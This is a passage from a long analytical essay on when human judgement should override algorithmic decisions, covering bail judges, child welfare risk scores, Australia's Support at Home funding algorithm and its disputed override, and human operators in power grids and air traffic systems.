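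The researchers had to estimate how often the low-scoring defendants the judge detained would have committed misconduct if released. They could do this because the court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so judges on similar shifts see similar defendants, and some judges release nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across the judges and extended the line to a 100% release rate to estimate the misconduct rate if every defendant below a given score had been released.

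About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, though this figure is much less certain (standard error 14 points). The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, and the better judges also tended to produce smaller racial disparities. Luck doesn't fully explain the differences, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise).

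The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did for defendants who looked similar on the information it used. Much as Goldberg had done with his clinicians, the researchers then built a model of the judges' decisions from that shared information alone. The better judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that private information helped the better judges and misled the weaker ones.

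In the records, weaker judges were less likely than better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact does much to predict misconduct. They were more likely to release people whose report noted an aggravating factor, which does predict it. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants dropped by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

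In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, those the researchers classed as "high-skill" put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race, than the other judges did. The sample is small, and the high-skill group includes some judges who may not have beaten the algorithm. The survey is therefore more useful as a source of ideas for training than as proof of what makes a good judge.

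This result may not extend to every professional. These judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. They had little private information and poor feedback, so the theory predicts that most of them would do badly. A nurse who spends an hour in someone's home can gather more private information.

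The researchers also propose adding the better judges' useful private information to the algorithm. If an agency can consistently record a fact such as a substance abuse diagnosis, the software can use it too, and the expert loses that advantage. She still has an advantage with facts that no one has recorded because they are too rare or too hard to put into words.

### Expertise or rationalisation?

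Professionals who disagree with a score often say that it misses the context. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examined this reasoning as it happened, using transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county let randomly chosen teams see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether authorities would remove the child from home within two years. These teams discussed the report and reached an assessment before they looked at the score and made their final decision.

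The teams never questioned a score that agreed with them. They found scores in the middle of the range useless because they had to either investigate a report or close it. The screen also showed how often children with each score had later left home, which might have made a middling score such as 12 easier to interpret, but the teams discussed only the score itself. When a score contradicted them, they usually looked for reasons it was wrong. One worker guessed a score would be 8, learned it was 15 and decided to stick with 8. Only two high scores changed a decision.

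Many of the reasons were sound and rested on the kind of facts that contextual judgement is supposed to supply. The tool used 460 pieces of historical data but nothing from the current report, so it could not account for an injury a child had just suffered. In one case, the team thought that old allegations against a biological parent had inflated the score, although the child was staying overnight with a step-parent. In four other cases, the family was already in contact with social workers or had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor.

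But the workers gave these reasons after they had made up their minds, and only for scores they disagreed with. The tool leaves out the current report even when its score matches the team's judgment. Some workers also misunderstood what went into the score, so they couldn't reliably say what it had missed. They expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the tool did not use them, and some admitted that they had not read the training materials.

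Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions, and interpreted this as confirmation that the scores rarely led workers to reconsider. This is weak evidence, because a team that ignored the score would still tend to agree with it if the score and the team's decisions reflected the same risk. The lack of an association may instead be because the tool predicted removal within two years, while the team had to decide whether the report justified an investigation now. With so few cases, the analysis could also have missed a moderate association.

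The order of the discussion may have mattered too. A preliminary decision helps against automation bias, but it may also have given the teams in Douglas County a position to defend. In Northampton, supervisors received the score together with the case records, and the score did change their actions. The counties differ in too many other ways to attribute the contrast to the order alone.

### How to tell the two apart

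The transcripts don't record what later happened to the children, so they can't show whether the teams were right. An agency could find out by recording each team's reason for disagreeing and then following the cases. Among children with a score of 17, if those whose families already had a counsellor suffer less later harm than the others, the caseworkers were using a fact that mattered. If there is no difference, the reason sounded good but didn't help predict harm.

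This comparison has a gap similar to the one in the bail data. The agency learns little about families it doesn't investigate, and an investigation may itself change what happens to a child. Assigning reports to teams at random would help, as the assignment of cases to judges did. Unplanned technical differences can also help. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large American county where a technical constraint allowed the case system to display the risk score in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. Such differences can show what the score changes, and outcome data could then show whether the changes were for the better.

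A test with closed cases would be quicker. Several teams could read the same file, some with a score of 4 and others with a score of 17. A team shown the low score might object that it misses a recent crisis, while a team shown the high score might object that it exaggerates old history. Both objections could be true of the same family, so one file would prove little. Teams would be rationalising if, across many files, they kept citing missing context to reject whichever score they saw and stuck to decisions that the outcomes did not support.

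The agency could also use the modelling exercise from the bail study. It would fit a model to a group of workers' past decisions using only the recorded data, then compare the outcomes of the workers' actual decisions with those of the model's decisions. If the workers do better than the model, their departures from their usual patterns contain useful information. If they do worse, those departures are mostly noise, however well the workers explain them.

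### Why years of service are weak evidence

Overrides are likely to help when the overseer has handled many similar cases in a reasonably predictable field, learned soon afterwards how they turned out, and knows relevant facts that the software lacks. She also needs a record of using those facts well. A job title and a long career show at most that she has handled many cases.

Angelova and colleagues found no significant relationship between a judge's performance and years of experience, a law degree or a past career as a prosecutor. Only a background in law enforcement predicted performance, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. With only 62 judges, the study could have missed a modest benefit of experience, but it would probably have detected a large one. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience produces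 expertise only when it comes with immediate, accurate feedback, which an unpredictable task can't provide. This is a reason to expect results like these.

Many researchers have evaluated child welfare algorithms, but according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), very few have considered the characteristics of the workers who use them. An agency that wants to know whether its senior staff make better override decisions will probably have to measure this itself.

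Two nurses with the same job title and twenty years' service at the agency might review the software's award of 20 hours to the woman who has had a stroke. One has visited the woman and knows that her daughter has moved away. This nurse returns to her clients every few months to see whether they are managing, and she has learned from earlier clients what happens when someone in that position gets too little help. The other nurse works in an office from the same survey answers the formula uses. She hears about past awards only when someone appeals, so she learns about some of the people who got too few hours and almost nothing about those who got too many.

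## Which public decisions need contextual judgement?

Whether a decision needs contextual judgement depends on which parts of it matter most to the result. A nurse who visits a stroke patient at home and a nurse who reads the patient's survey answers in an office handle different parts of the same decision, and software can do some of those parts better than either nurse.

### The steps of a decision

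Someone first has to find out the facts. Software asks every applicant all the same questions and can fetch records from other agencies in seconds, but it gets answers only to the questions its designers thought of. An applicant who is proud of coping alone may say that she washes without help. A nurse visiting her home can see that nobody has used the shower for weeks, and ask again.

Someone then has to decide whether to believe the answers. Software is good at finding contradictions between records but bad at working out what they mean. In Robodebt, many people whose tax and welfare records did not match had simply earned more in some weeks than in others.

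The assessor also has to fit the facts into categories. Software treats a tick beside "needs some help with walking" the same way every time, but the hard part is choosing the right box. The woman may walk to the toilet on a good day and need two people to get her there on a bad one, and the assessor has to choose one box to cover both days.

Many laws use open-ended criteria such as "reasonable" or "in need", because legislators can't list every situation in advance. Programmers can replace such a word with a points scale, or train a model on past decisions. Both make results more predictable, but a points scale applies one definition of "in need" to everyone, and a trained model repeats officials' past interpretations, including their mistakes. A language model can write a good argument that an expense is reasonable, but with a slightly different prompt it will often argue the opposite.

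Sometimes a case comes up that the people who wrote the rule never imagined. Software can flag an unusual combination of answers, but not a fact that nobody entered, such as that the neighbour who lifts a woman out of bed each morning is about to have an operation.

After making a decision, the agency owes the applicant reasons. Software that follows fixed rules can print every answer and threshold behind a result, whereas people often give reasons they thought of afterwards, as the caseworkers in Douglas County seem to have done. But a list of scores is little use to an applicant who wants to object that the rule makes no sense in her situation. She needs to talk to someone who understands her situation and has the authority to change the result.

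### Discretion moves to the designers

The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that teachers, police officers and welfare workers make policy as well as carry it out. They have too many clients, too little time and rules that are vague or contradictory, so they work out routines for deciding who gets what, and those routines become the policy the public experiences. Lipsky thought officials would always need some discretion, because their clients' situations are too complicated to reduce to a set programme. But he also described how overworked officials ration help by making people wait, favour the clients most likely to succeed, and fall back on stereotypes.

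Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers changed this discretion in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. In a street-level agency, an official meets the client and decides from a file. In a screen-level agency, the official fills in fields and the computer makes much of the decision. In a system-level agency, no official decides individual cases, and the remaining staff build the system, manage it or answer questions from the public. Discretion then belongs to the people who turn the law into code. For example, a designer who chooses the score at which "some help" becomes "a lot of help" decides thousands of cases without meeting the applicants.

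Designers can also undo the legislature's choices by accident. Australia changed its law in 2022 to give officials more discretion over whether to cut off a job seeker's payments. Nobody added a step for using this discretion to the largely automated system, which kept stopping payments incorrectly for over two years, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The responsible agencies accepted the recommendations in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025).

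### How Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool sets a budget

The Australian government deliberately removed officials' discretion in aged care. Since 1 November 2025, older people who want publicly funded help at home have applied to the Support at Home programme. An assessor interviews each applicant and enters the answers into a digital form, the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the applicant's funding class, and another sets their priority in the queue.

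The funding algorithm combines two scores with a check for significant "compounding factors". The functional independence score runs from 0 to 48, and a low score means the applicant can do little for herself. The "needs met" score runs from 0 to 36 and measures how far her present help covers what she needs. The check for compounding factors uses her answers about memory and medication, social life, continence, carers, psychological health and frailty. The ranges below come from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final draft of the new Aged Care Rules* (2025), and the rules as made may differ in detail.

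| Functional independence | Needs met | Class without significant compounding factors | Class with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–34 | 30–36 | 1 | 2 |
| 30–34 | 0–29 | 2 | 3 |
| 25–29 | 28–36 | 3 | 4 |
| 25–29 | 0–27 | 4 | 5 |
| 0–24 | 29–36 | 5 | 6 |
| 0–24 | 23–28 | 6 | 7 |
| 0–24 | 0–22 | 7 | 8 |

Most people with a functional independence score of 35 or more go to a more basic programme, though some qualify for class 1. Annual budgets range from $11,010 in class 1 to $80,137 in class 8, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026).

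Suppose our applicant scores 25 for functional independence and 20 for needs met, and has no significant compounding factors. This puts her in class 4, with a budget of $30,469 a year. If the assessor had scored her functional independence at 24, the applicant would be in class 7 and get $59,660. Any system of bands has cutoffs, but here a single point nearly doubles the budget. The assessor can't choose the class, but how she scores one answer, such as one about dressing, may matter more than most overrides would.

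The draft rules order the queue by points, giving two for an urgent need for services and one each for living alone, having a cognitive impairment, being Aboriginal or a Torres Strait Islander, being homeless or at risk of it, and having waited more than six months in a small rural or remote community. Five points make a case urgent, four make it high priority, and two or three make it medium.

This list leaves out how fast a person is getting worse, which matters for people with motor neurone disease. The disease paralyses people, sometimes within months, and often spares their thinking. A woman in Sydney who has it and lives with her husband gets two points for urgent need and nothing else, so she is medium priority however fast she declines. Even if she lived alone and also had dementia, she would have only four points. One family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who has a progressive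 neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*. On 3 June 2026, after several such cases, the government announced a separate priority pathway for motor neurone disease, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The pathway does not help people with other diseases that the list fails to account for.

Assessors can describe such circumstances in free-text notes, but the algorithm does not use them. Officials confirmed this at a Senate hearing described in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. They said the notes help assessors write a support plan after the algorithm has set the budget. A note that our applicant is unsteady when she turns from the sink can therefore change how she spends her money but not how much she gets.

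### The end of the override

Early guidance had promised assessors a way to override the result. Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law show that it planned to issue a new edition of the assessors' manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began. The new edition limited overrides to residential care, transition care after hospital, and short-term programmes such as end-of-life care. Assessors were not to use the override function to move someone from class 3 to class 4, for example. The function remained in the software, and the department planned to monitor who used it.

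The department's reason was that the rules prescribe the criteria for each class so exactly that nobody may legally recommend or approve a different class. It made no exception for First Nations applicants, although it told assessors to consider the culturally appropriate tests within the tool. In its prepared answers for assessors, the department responded to the objection that it was removing their ability to exercise clinical judgement by saying that they would still use this judgement when completing the assessment.

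Julia Atkinson, a senior official in the department, similarly told senators that the human decision is to run the algorithm and to confirm that the data accurately represent the person. In the notation of Chiodo and colleagues, the award is still *g(x)*, the machine's function of the data, and the assessor can influence only *x*. The example of the single point shows that this influence is real. But an assessor who thinks the class is wrong must either accept it or adjust her answers until the algorithm produces the class she thinks is right. If she adjusts them, the records will hide the inconsistency in the decisions.

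### The case for removing discretion

The government had a serious reason for removing the override. Greg Pugh, who runs home support at the department, told the Senate hearing that under the old system people with similar clinical needs often got vastly different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of approved packages were at level four, the highest, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%.

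If two women have the same needs and one gets twice as much care because a more generous nurse happened to visit, the other has suffered an injustice, even if each nurse can defend her own decision. She will probably never find out, because she sees only her own award. Money is also limited, so generosity to one applicant can mean a longer wait for another. An override could bring the problem back, since the same assessors would decide when to use it.

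Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation of this kind noise, and their book *Noise* (2021) gives many examples. When underwriters at an insurance company priced the same cases separately, executives expected any two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. Among American asylum judges who received their cases at random, one admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%.

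Noise does damage even if the errors cancel out on average. The authors use a standard formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose that women exactly like our applicant need 35 hours of care, and that nurses award them 35 hours on average with a standard deviation of 8. The nurses' mean squared error is 0² + 8² = 64. A formula that gives all these women 30 hours scores 5² + 0² = 25. It does better than the nurses although it is wrong every time. A formula that gives them all 20 hours scores 225 and does much worse. The formula wins as long as it is less than 8 hours out. (Squaring makes large errors count for more, and it treats an hour too many as no better than an hour too few, which a disabled person might dispute.)

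Research on prediction supports the same conclusion. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and found that simple statistical methods matched or beat clinicians in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues (2000), whose review of 136 studies Kahneman and Klein cite, found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, which suggests that a home visit may not improve a decision.

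Meehl also pointed out that a formula may predict well whether a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that the professor broke his leg this morning will predict better. Contextual judgement works best with facts like this, which are rare, easy to verify and obviously decisive. People tend to think they have found such a fact far more often than they have, so letting them override the formula whenever a case seems special would bring back much of the noise.

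### How far the argument reaches

Most studies that favour formulas compare predictions with something that happened later, such as a relapse. No later event shows that a woman needed 35 hours. The Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* says the gold standard would be to follow people with different assessments and find out which services gave them good results, but that no public evidence shows anyone did this. The designers used experts' estimates of the support people would need. Combining many experts' opinions reduces noise but can't correct an error most of them share.

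The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review data from 22,002 assessments, collected in a trial that began in April 2023. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a classification used alongside funding assessments without directly determining funding, and it called a period of such use prudent. Its brief did not include judging whether the system was good enough to replace the human decision-maker. Fewer than 3% of the people in the trial took the tests for incontinence or the depression scale, probably because the rest did not meet the criteria for them. Any estimate of how those conditions add to someone's needs is therefore based on at most about 660 people per test.

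Pugh's figures are also weaker evidence of inconsistency than they seem. A region may approve more high-level packages because its applicants are older or sicker. He cited $4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that assessors had awarded too much in some cases, but people also leave money unspent when they can't find a carer. To measure noise, the department would need to have several assessors evaluate the same applicants, as the insurance company did with its cases.

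The same test would show how consistent the new system is. The algorithm gives identical results for identical inputs, but assessors still produce those inputs, and they conduct about 24% of assessments by telephone. If two assessors often score the same applicant a point or two apart, that gap can move the applicant into a different class and make a difference of tens of thousands of dollars.

### What happened to people who objected

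An applicant who disagrees with her class has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. An early count given at the Senate hearing showed about 800 requests since 1 November 2025. The department had finished 181 reviews and changed the decision in 24 of them, or 13%. Liao reports that by early June 2026 it had finished 606 of 989 requests. It had affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants had withdrawn 215 requests, and the department had found that 102 had no legal standing. That leaves 65 of the 606 unexplained. In all of 2024–25, under the old system, applicants made 170 requests.

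Reviewers changed the decision in 22% of finished cases, or 59% of those in which they either affirmed or changed it. Neither figure measures how often the algorithm gets a class wrong, because people who ask for a review usually think they got too little, while those who got too much have no reason to complain. Asking also takes energy, and often help from a relative or an advocate who knows the system. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so at that pace fewer than one applicant in a hundred asked for a review.

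A review may also miss the errors that matter most here. If reviewers have to apply the same ranges as the algorithm, they can change a class only when an input was wrong. A woman with accurate scores but a class too low for her would lose her review, and her award would appear as correct in the statistics.

### The Ombudsman, the Senate and the government

On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Nobody outside the department could tell from public information how the system turned answers into results. The rules set out the two scores, but not the equations for the compounding factors. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman did not yet know whether outside experts could use it to reproduce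 a result.

Anderson wrote that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", as quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. This challenges the government on consistency, its reason for giving up the override. Anderson criticised how the department built, explained and supervised the system, but he did not test the algorithm's clinical accuracy.

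The ombudsman mainly recommends that the law let the officials who approve assessments substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. But the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. This complicates his recommendation because the power would be most useful in the hands of people with clinical expertise.

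The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to a narrower arrangement in which assessors refer doubtful results to it in complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. The health and aged care ministers conceded that the system "isn't always getting it right", and the government has commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

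By early July 2026 the Senate had passed an opposition bill to restore the override, against the votes of the governing Labor Party (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). In November a Senate committee made 19 recommendations in an interim report and again called for an immediate law change to let clinicians override the algorithms (Head Topics, *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*). Senators argued that the tools frequently underestimate need. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, replied that Labor had doubled the aged care budget to $44 billion and that some of the money remained unspent because providers lacked capacity. Labor's senators reserved their view until the final report, due in November 2027.

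Both sides now accept that somebody should be able to correct the algorithm in some cases, but they disagree about who. A small central team can apply the same standard across the country more easily than thousands of assessors can, which keeps some of the consistency the government wanted. But the team will work from a file, while the assessor has visited the person's home. If a case is referred, the team won't learn anything she noticed there but couldn't put into words.

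### Arkansas made the same trade

Arkansas used to let nurses decide how many hours of home care a person received each week, but it replaced their discretion with an algorithm. The algorithm used about 60 descriptions, symptoms and ailments to sort people into categories, each with a fixed number of weekly hours, as Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had received 56 hours a week when a nurse decided. After her assessment in 2016, the algorithm reduced this to 32, although her condition had not improved.

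The Arkansas nurses still filled in the survey, and their answers reintroduced the variation that the algorithm was supposed to remove. One assessor answered a question about foot problems by recording that the client had none, because the client was an amputee. Kevin De Liban, the legal aid lawyer who sued the state, told Lecher that the same people got wildly different scores in different assessments although their condition had not changed. His account comes from one side of a lawsuit, but one would expect such differences when a system has sharp category boundaries and assessors have to interpret the questions.

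Australia told people more than Arkansas did. It wrote its score ranges into public rules, so an applicant who knows her scores can check most of the calculation. Arkansas lost in court for giving too little notice of its rules, but it could still bring in another algorithm. Australia's Ombudsman has asked for better explanations and an override, and the department could likewise provide the explanations without the override.

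### Where the law draws the line

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of appreciation (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). An official has discretion if the law lets her choose what to do once the facts are settled, as when it says she "may" waive a fee. She has a margin of appreciation if the courts leave it to her to judge whether an open-ended term applies, as when an examiner assesses a candidate.

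This rules out less than it seems to. German courts normally decide for themselves what a vague term means, so a word like "need" does not by itself create a margin of appreciation. Social benefits also have their own provision, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, which permits full automation unless there is reason for an official to deal with the individual case. Software can't reliably identify such a reason if it depends on a fact outside its data. A companion rule in section 24 of the Administrative Procedure Act partly deals with this by requiring authorities that automate to consider relevant facts that the applicant raises and the automated procedure would miss.

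A government can also satisfy a rule like section 35a by removing the official's discretion before automating the decision. Australia's aged care rules, for example, determine how much help a person needs by adding up scores, which leaves the official no discretion. A rule like section 35a therefore protects contextual judgement only where the legislature has already decided to keep it.

Finland's 2023 amendments to its Administrative Procedure Act let an authority automate a decision if the case contains nothing that calls for individual consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. People must write the processing rules in advance, which in practice excludes models that derive rules from data. The person affected must generally be able to ask for a review. Under such a law, a nurse could decide how much help our applicant needs with washing and moving about, and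 software could then calculate the payment and issue the notice. The authority has to recognise in advance which facts call for judgement, so the Finnish approach is better at protecting the judgements people expect to make than at catching an unforeseen fact that should change the decision.

In Australia, the next dispute is over disability support. The National Disability Insurance Scheme is moving towards computer-guided tools that generate a person's budget after an assessment of their support needs, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. Australian lawyers would call such a decision evaluative, because someone has to weigh a person's circumstances against an open standard. By 1 July 2026, a Senate committee had recommended passing the government's bill to amend the scheme, on condition that the government supply a reform roadmap and further clarifications and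 that the states deliver the supports they had promised, Ability News reported. The Greens wanted the government to withdraw the bill, and Senator David Pocock wanted more scrutiny.

### Matching the method to the decision

Most decisions should be shared between software and people. Home care has a fixed budget and assessors who may disagree widely, which favours a formula. But it also depends on facts that someone has to see and on a disputed standard, which favour human judgement. A reasonable compromise would let software propose a class and a qualified assessor depart from it when she can point to a specific fact that the scores leave out. The agency would then have to check whether some assessors find such facts much more often than others who see similar applicants.

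| Feature of the decision | Favours automation | Favours advice to a person | Favours a person's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the facts are | In reliable records | Partly in records, partly in conversation | In what someone sees or hears, or in whether an account is credible |
| The criterion | A number, a date or a fixed list | An open standard with many comparable past cases | An open standard whose meaning is in dispute |
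| Unforeseen cases | Rare, and easy for the applicant to report | Occasional, and a qualified person would recognise them | Frequent, or hard for the applicant to explain |
| Agreement between officials on the same case | Low, and the software predicts outcomes better than they do | Mixed, with some officials better than the software | High among those who have met the applicant |
| Later evidence of who was right | Plentiful and quick | Slow, or available for only some cases | None beyond expert opinion |
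| Cost of a mistake | Small and easy to reverse | Serious but correctable on review | Severe or irreversible |
| What the law provides | One correct result for each set of facts | Guidance from which an official may depart | A choice that the official has to justify to the person |

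## What do human operators add in automated infrastructure?

A power grid has to match supply to demand from second to second, so its operators can't take a week to check a decision, as an agency can when it doubts a home care award. Automatic devices do most of the fast work on the grid and a growing share of it in air traffic systems and waterworks. The people who oversee these networks are useful if they notice what the automation misses or can take over when it stops.

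### What operators do while the automation runs

In a power grid, protective relays disconnect a damaged line in a fraction of a second, and software adjusts the output of power plants every few seconds. Operators look further ahead. On a hot afternoon, they work out which lines will be near their limits at four o'clock and what would happen if one failed. On 14 August 2003, an operator at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, saw voltages sagging and telephoned nine power plants in 15 minutes to ask for more support, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004).

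Operators also check instruments against each other, because sensors fail and screens freeze. A waterworks operator can test a sample by hand to see whether the chlorine meter is right. If the readings conflict and no alarm shows the cause, she has to diagnose the fault. Falling pressure could mean a burst main, a stuck valve or a broken gauge, and each requires a different response.

Much of operators' work involves other organisations. Neighbouring grid companies can see parts of the network that an operator can't, and air traffic managers agree with other countries on how many aircraft to accept. Operators may also have to run the system by hand if the automation fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks while taking away their chances to practise.

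### Stages and levels of automation

Designers can automate some parts of this work and leave the rest to people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four stages, each of which can have a low or high level of automation. For an overloaded power line, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Low level | High level |
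|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Software displays every reading | Software selects the readings that seem important |
| Analysing information | Software plots the load over time | Software predicts when the line will overload |
| Choosing an action | Software lists several ways to relieve the line | Software picks one |
| Carrying out the action | The operator switches the line from a keyboard | Software switches it |

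A system can have a high level of automation at one stage and a low level at another. Australia's aged care tool, for example, chooses the funding class by itself, but an assessor still gathers nearly all the information.

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments to see how people's performance changes as automation increases. They ranked the designs in each experiment from least to most automated, then compared that ranking with the results. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if every step towards more automation raised the outcome, −1 if every step lowered it, and around 0 if there was no consistent pattern.

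| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved routine work, but it reduced people's situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing and is likely to do next) and made them worse at taking over. Workload fell overall, but the drop just missed statistical significance, and in two experiments workload rose sharply.

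The trade-off was largest when a design went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing an action makes people keep track of the situation, so they lose track of it when software chooses for them.

This explanation is plausible, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. The individual results imply that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same Berlin research group ran both. Most participants across the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

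Even if the trade-off is real, more automation may still be the better choice. Let *p* be the share of the time that the automation is broken, *G* the gain from more automation while it works, and *L* the extra loss while it is broken. The additional automation is worthwhile if

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*.

If the automation is broken 0.1% of the time, the loss when it is broken has to be 999 times the gain when it works for the two to cancel out. That is unlikely for a system that schedules maintenance, but possible for one whose failure could black out a region.

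### The blackout of August 2003

About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power on 14 August 2003. The failure began in northern Ohio, where contact with overgrown trees disconnected FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines. The grid was still secure at 15:05, just before the first of the critical lines failed, and the uncontrollable cascade did not begin until 16:06. FirstEnergy's operators had an hour in which they might have acted, but they did not know that their alarm software had stopped working at about 14:14.

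| Time | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software froze | Nobody |
| 14:27 | A line disconnected and reconnected itself | A neighbouring utility, AEP, which telephoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server failed | FirstEnergy's IT staff, through an automatic page |
| 14:54 | The backup server failed | FirstEnergy's IT staff, through another page |
| 15:08 | IT staff restarted the main server, but the alarms stayed frozen | Nobody. The diagnostics looked normal |

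The IT staff knew that the servers had failed but did not tell the operators, who would have understood what that meant for the grid. After the restart, the IT staff trusted the diagnostics and did not ask the control room whether alarms were coming in again. One phone call might have closed this gap between the two groups. The same gap separates the nurse who can see that an award is wrong from the programmer who could find the error in the code.

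The operators could have discovered the failure themselves. Charts in the control room showed flat lines, and screens that normally refreshed within three seconds sometimes took nearly a minute. Outside callers reported line failures for which FirstEnergy had no alarm, but the operators relied on their outdated information and discounted the reports. The Task Force found that FirstEnergy had not adequately trained them to recognise an emergency. They also had no map display of the grid, which would have made a missing line obvious.

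The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw reliability across the region, should also have caught the problem. Its software estimated the state of the grid and tested whether the grid could survive another failure. Shortly after noon the software produced a bad result, so an analyst switched off the automatic cycle that ran it every five minutes while he investigated. He diagnosed the fault correctly and got a good result, but forgot to switch the cycle back on before going to lunch.

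MISO's staff discovered this at about 14:40, but the software failed again because it lacked the status of a line in southern Ohio. An operator mistakenly said that the line was working, and nobody called the neighbouring coordinator to check until about 15:29. The software returned to full automatic operation two minutes before the cascade. MISO's staff had enough expertise to repair their model of the grid, but they took too long to get the line's correct status, which another organisation already had.

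By 15:46, the only step that might have prevented the blackout was cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. Nobody tried this, and it may already have been too late. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, which set reliability standards for the North American grid, attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed".

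That is a sensible way to assign responsibility, since organisations decide whether to trim trees and train operators. But better operators may not have been the only remedy. A monitor could have sounded an alert when the alarm software froze, but FirstEnergy had none. A device that automatically cut demand when voltage fell would not have depended on the operators' awareness.

### The attack on Ukraine's distributors

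On 23 December 2015, attackers used the remote controls of three Ukrainian electricity distributors to open breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to some 225,000 customers. They also damaged the devices that connected control rooms to substations, wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre and the SANS Institute, a security training company.

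Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* (2016) that an operator at one company watched the cursor move across his screen and open breakers while his mouse did not respond. He understood what was happening but could not stop it. Of the four conditions for effective oversight, he had epistemic access but had lost causal power.

The distributors restored that power within about six hours by sending crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. The crews needed to know where each breaker was and how to operate it, and they needed someone to coordinate the switching, because closing a breaker at the wrong time can damage equipment or injure a colleague. The breakers also needed manual controls. According to Zetter, workers still had to operate the breakers by hand two months later because the attackers had damaged so much equipment.

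Of these cases, this one most clearly supports keeping manual skills, but the crews were reversing a set of switching actions on largely intact equipment. Running a whole transmission network by hand would be far harder, and a utility with few field staff might take much longer to reach its substations.

### The British flight-plan failure

On 28 August 2023, the software that processes flight plans for NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, shut down. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million in total, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator.

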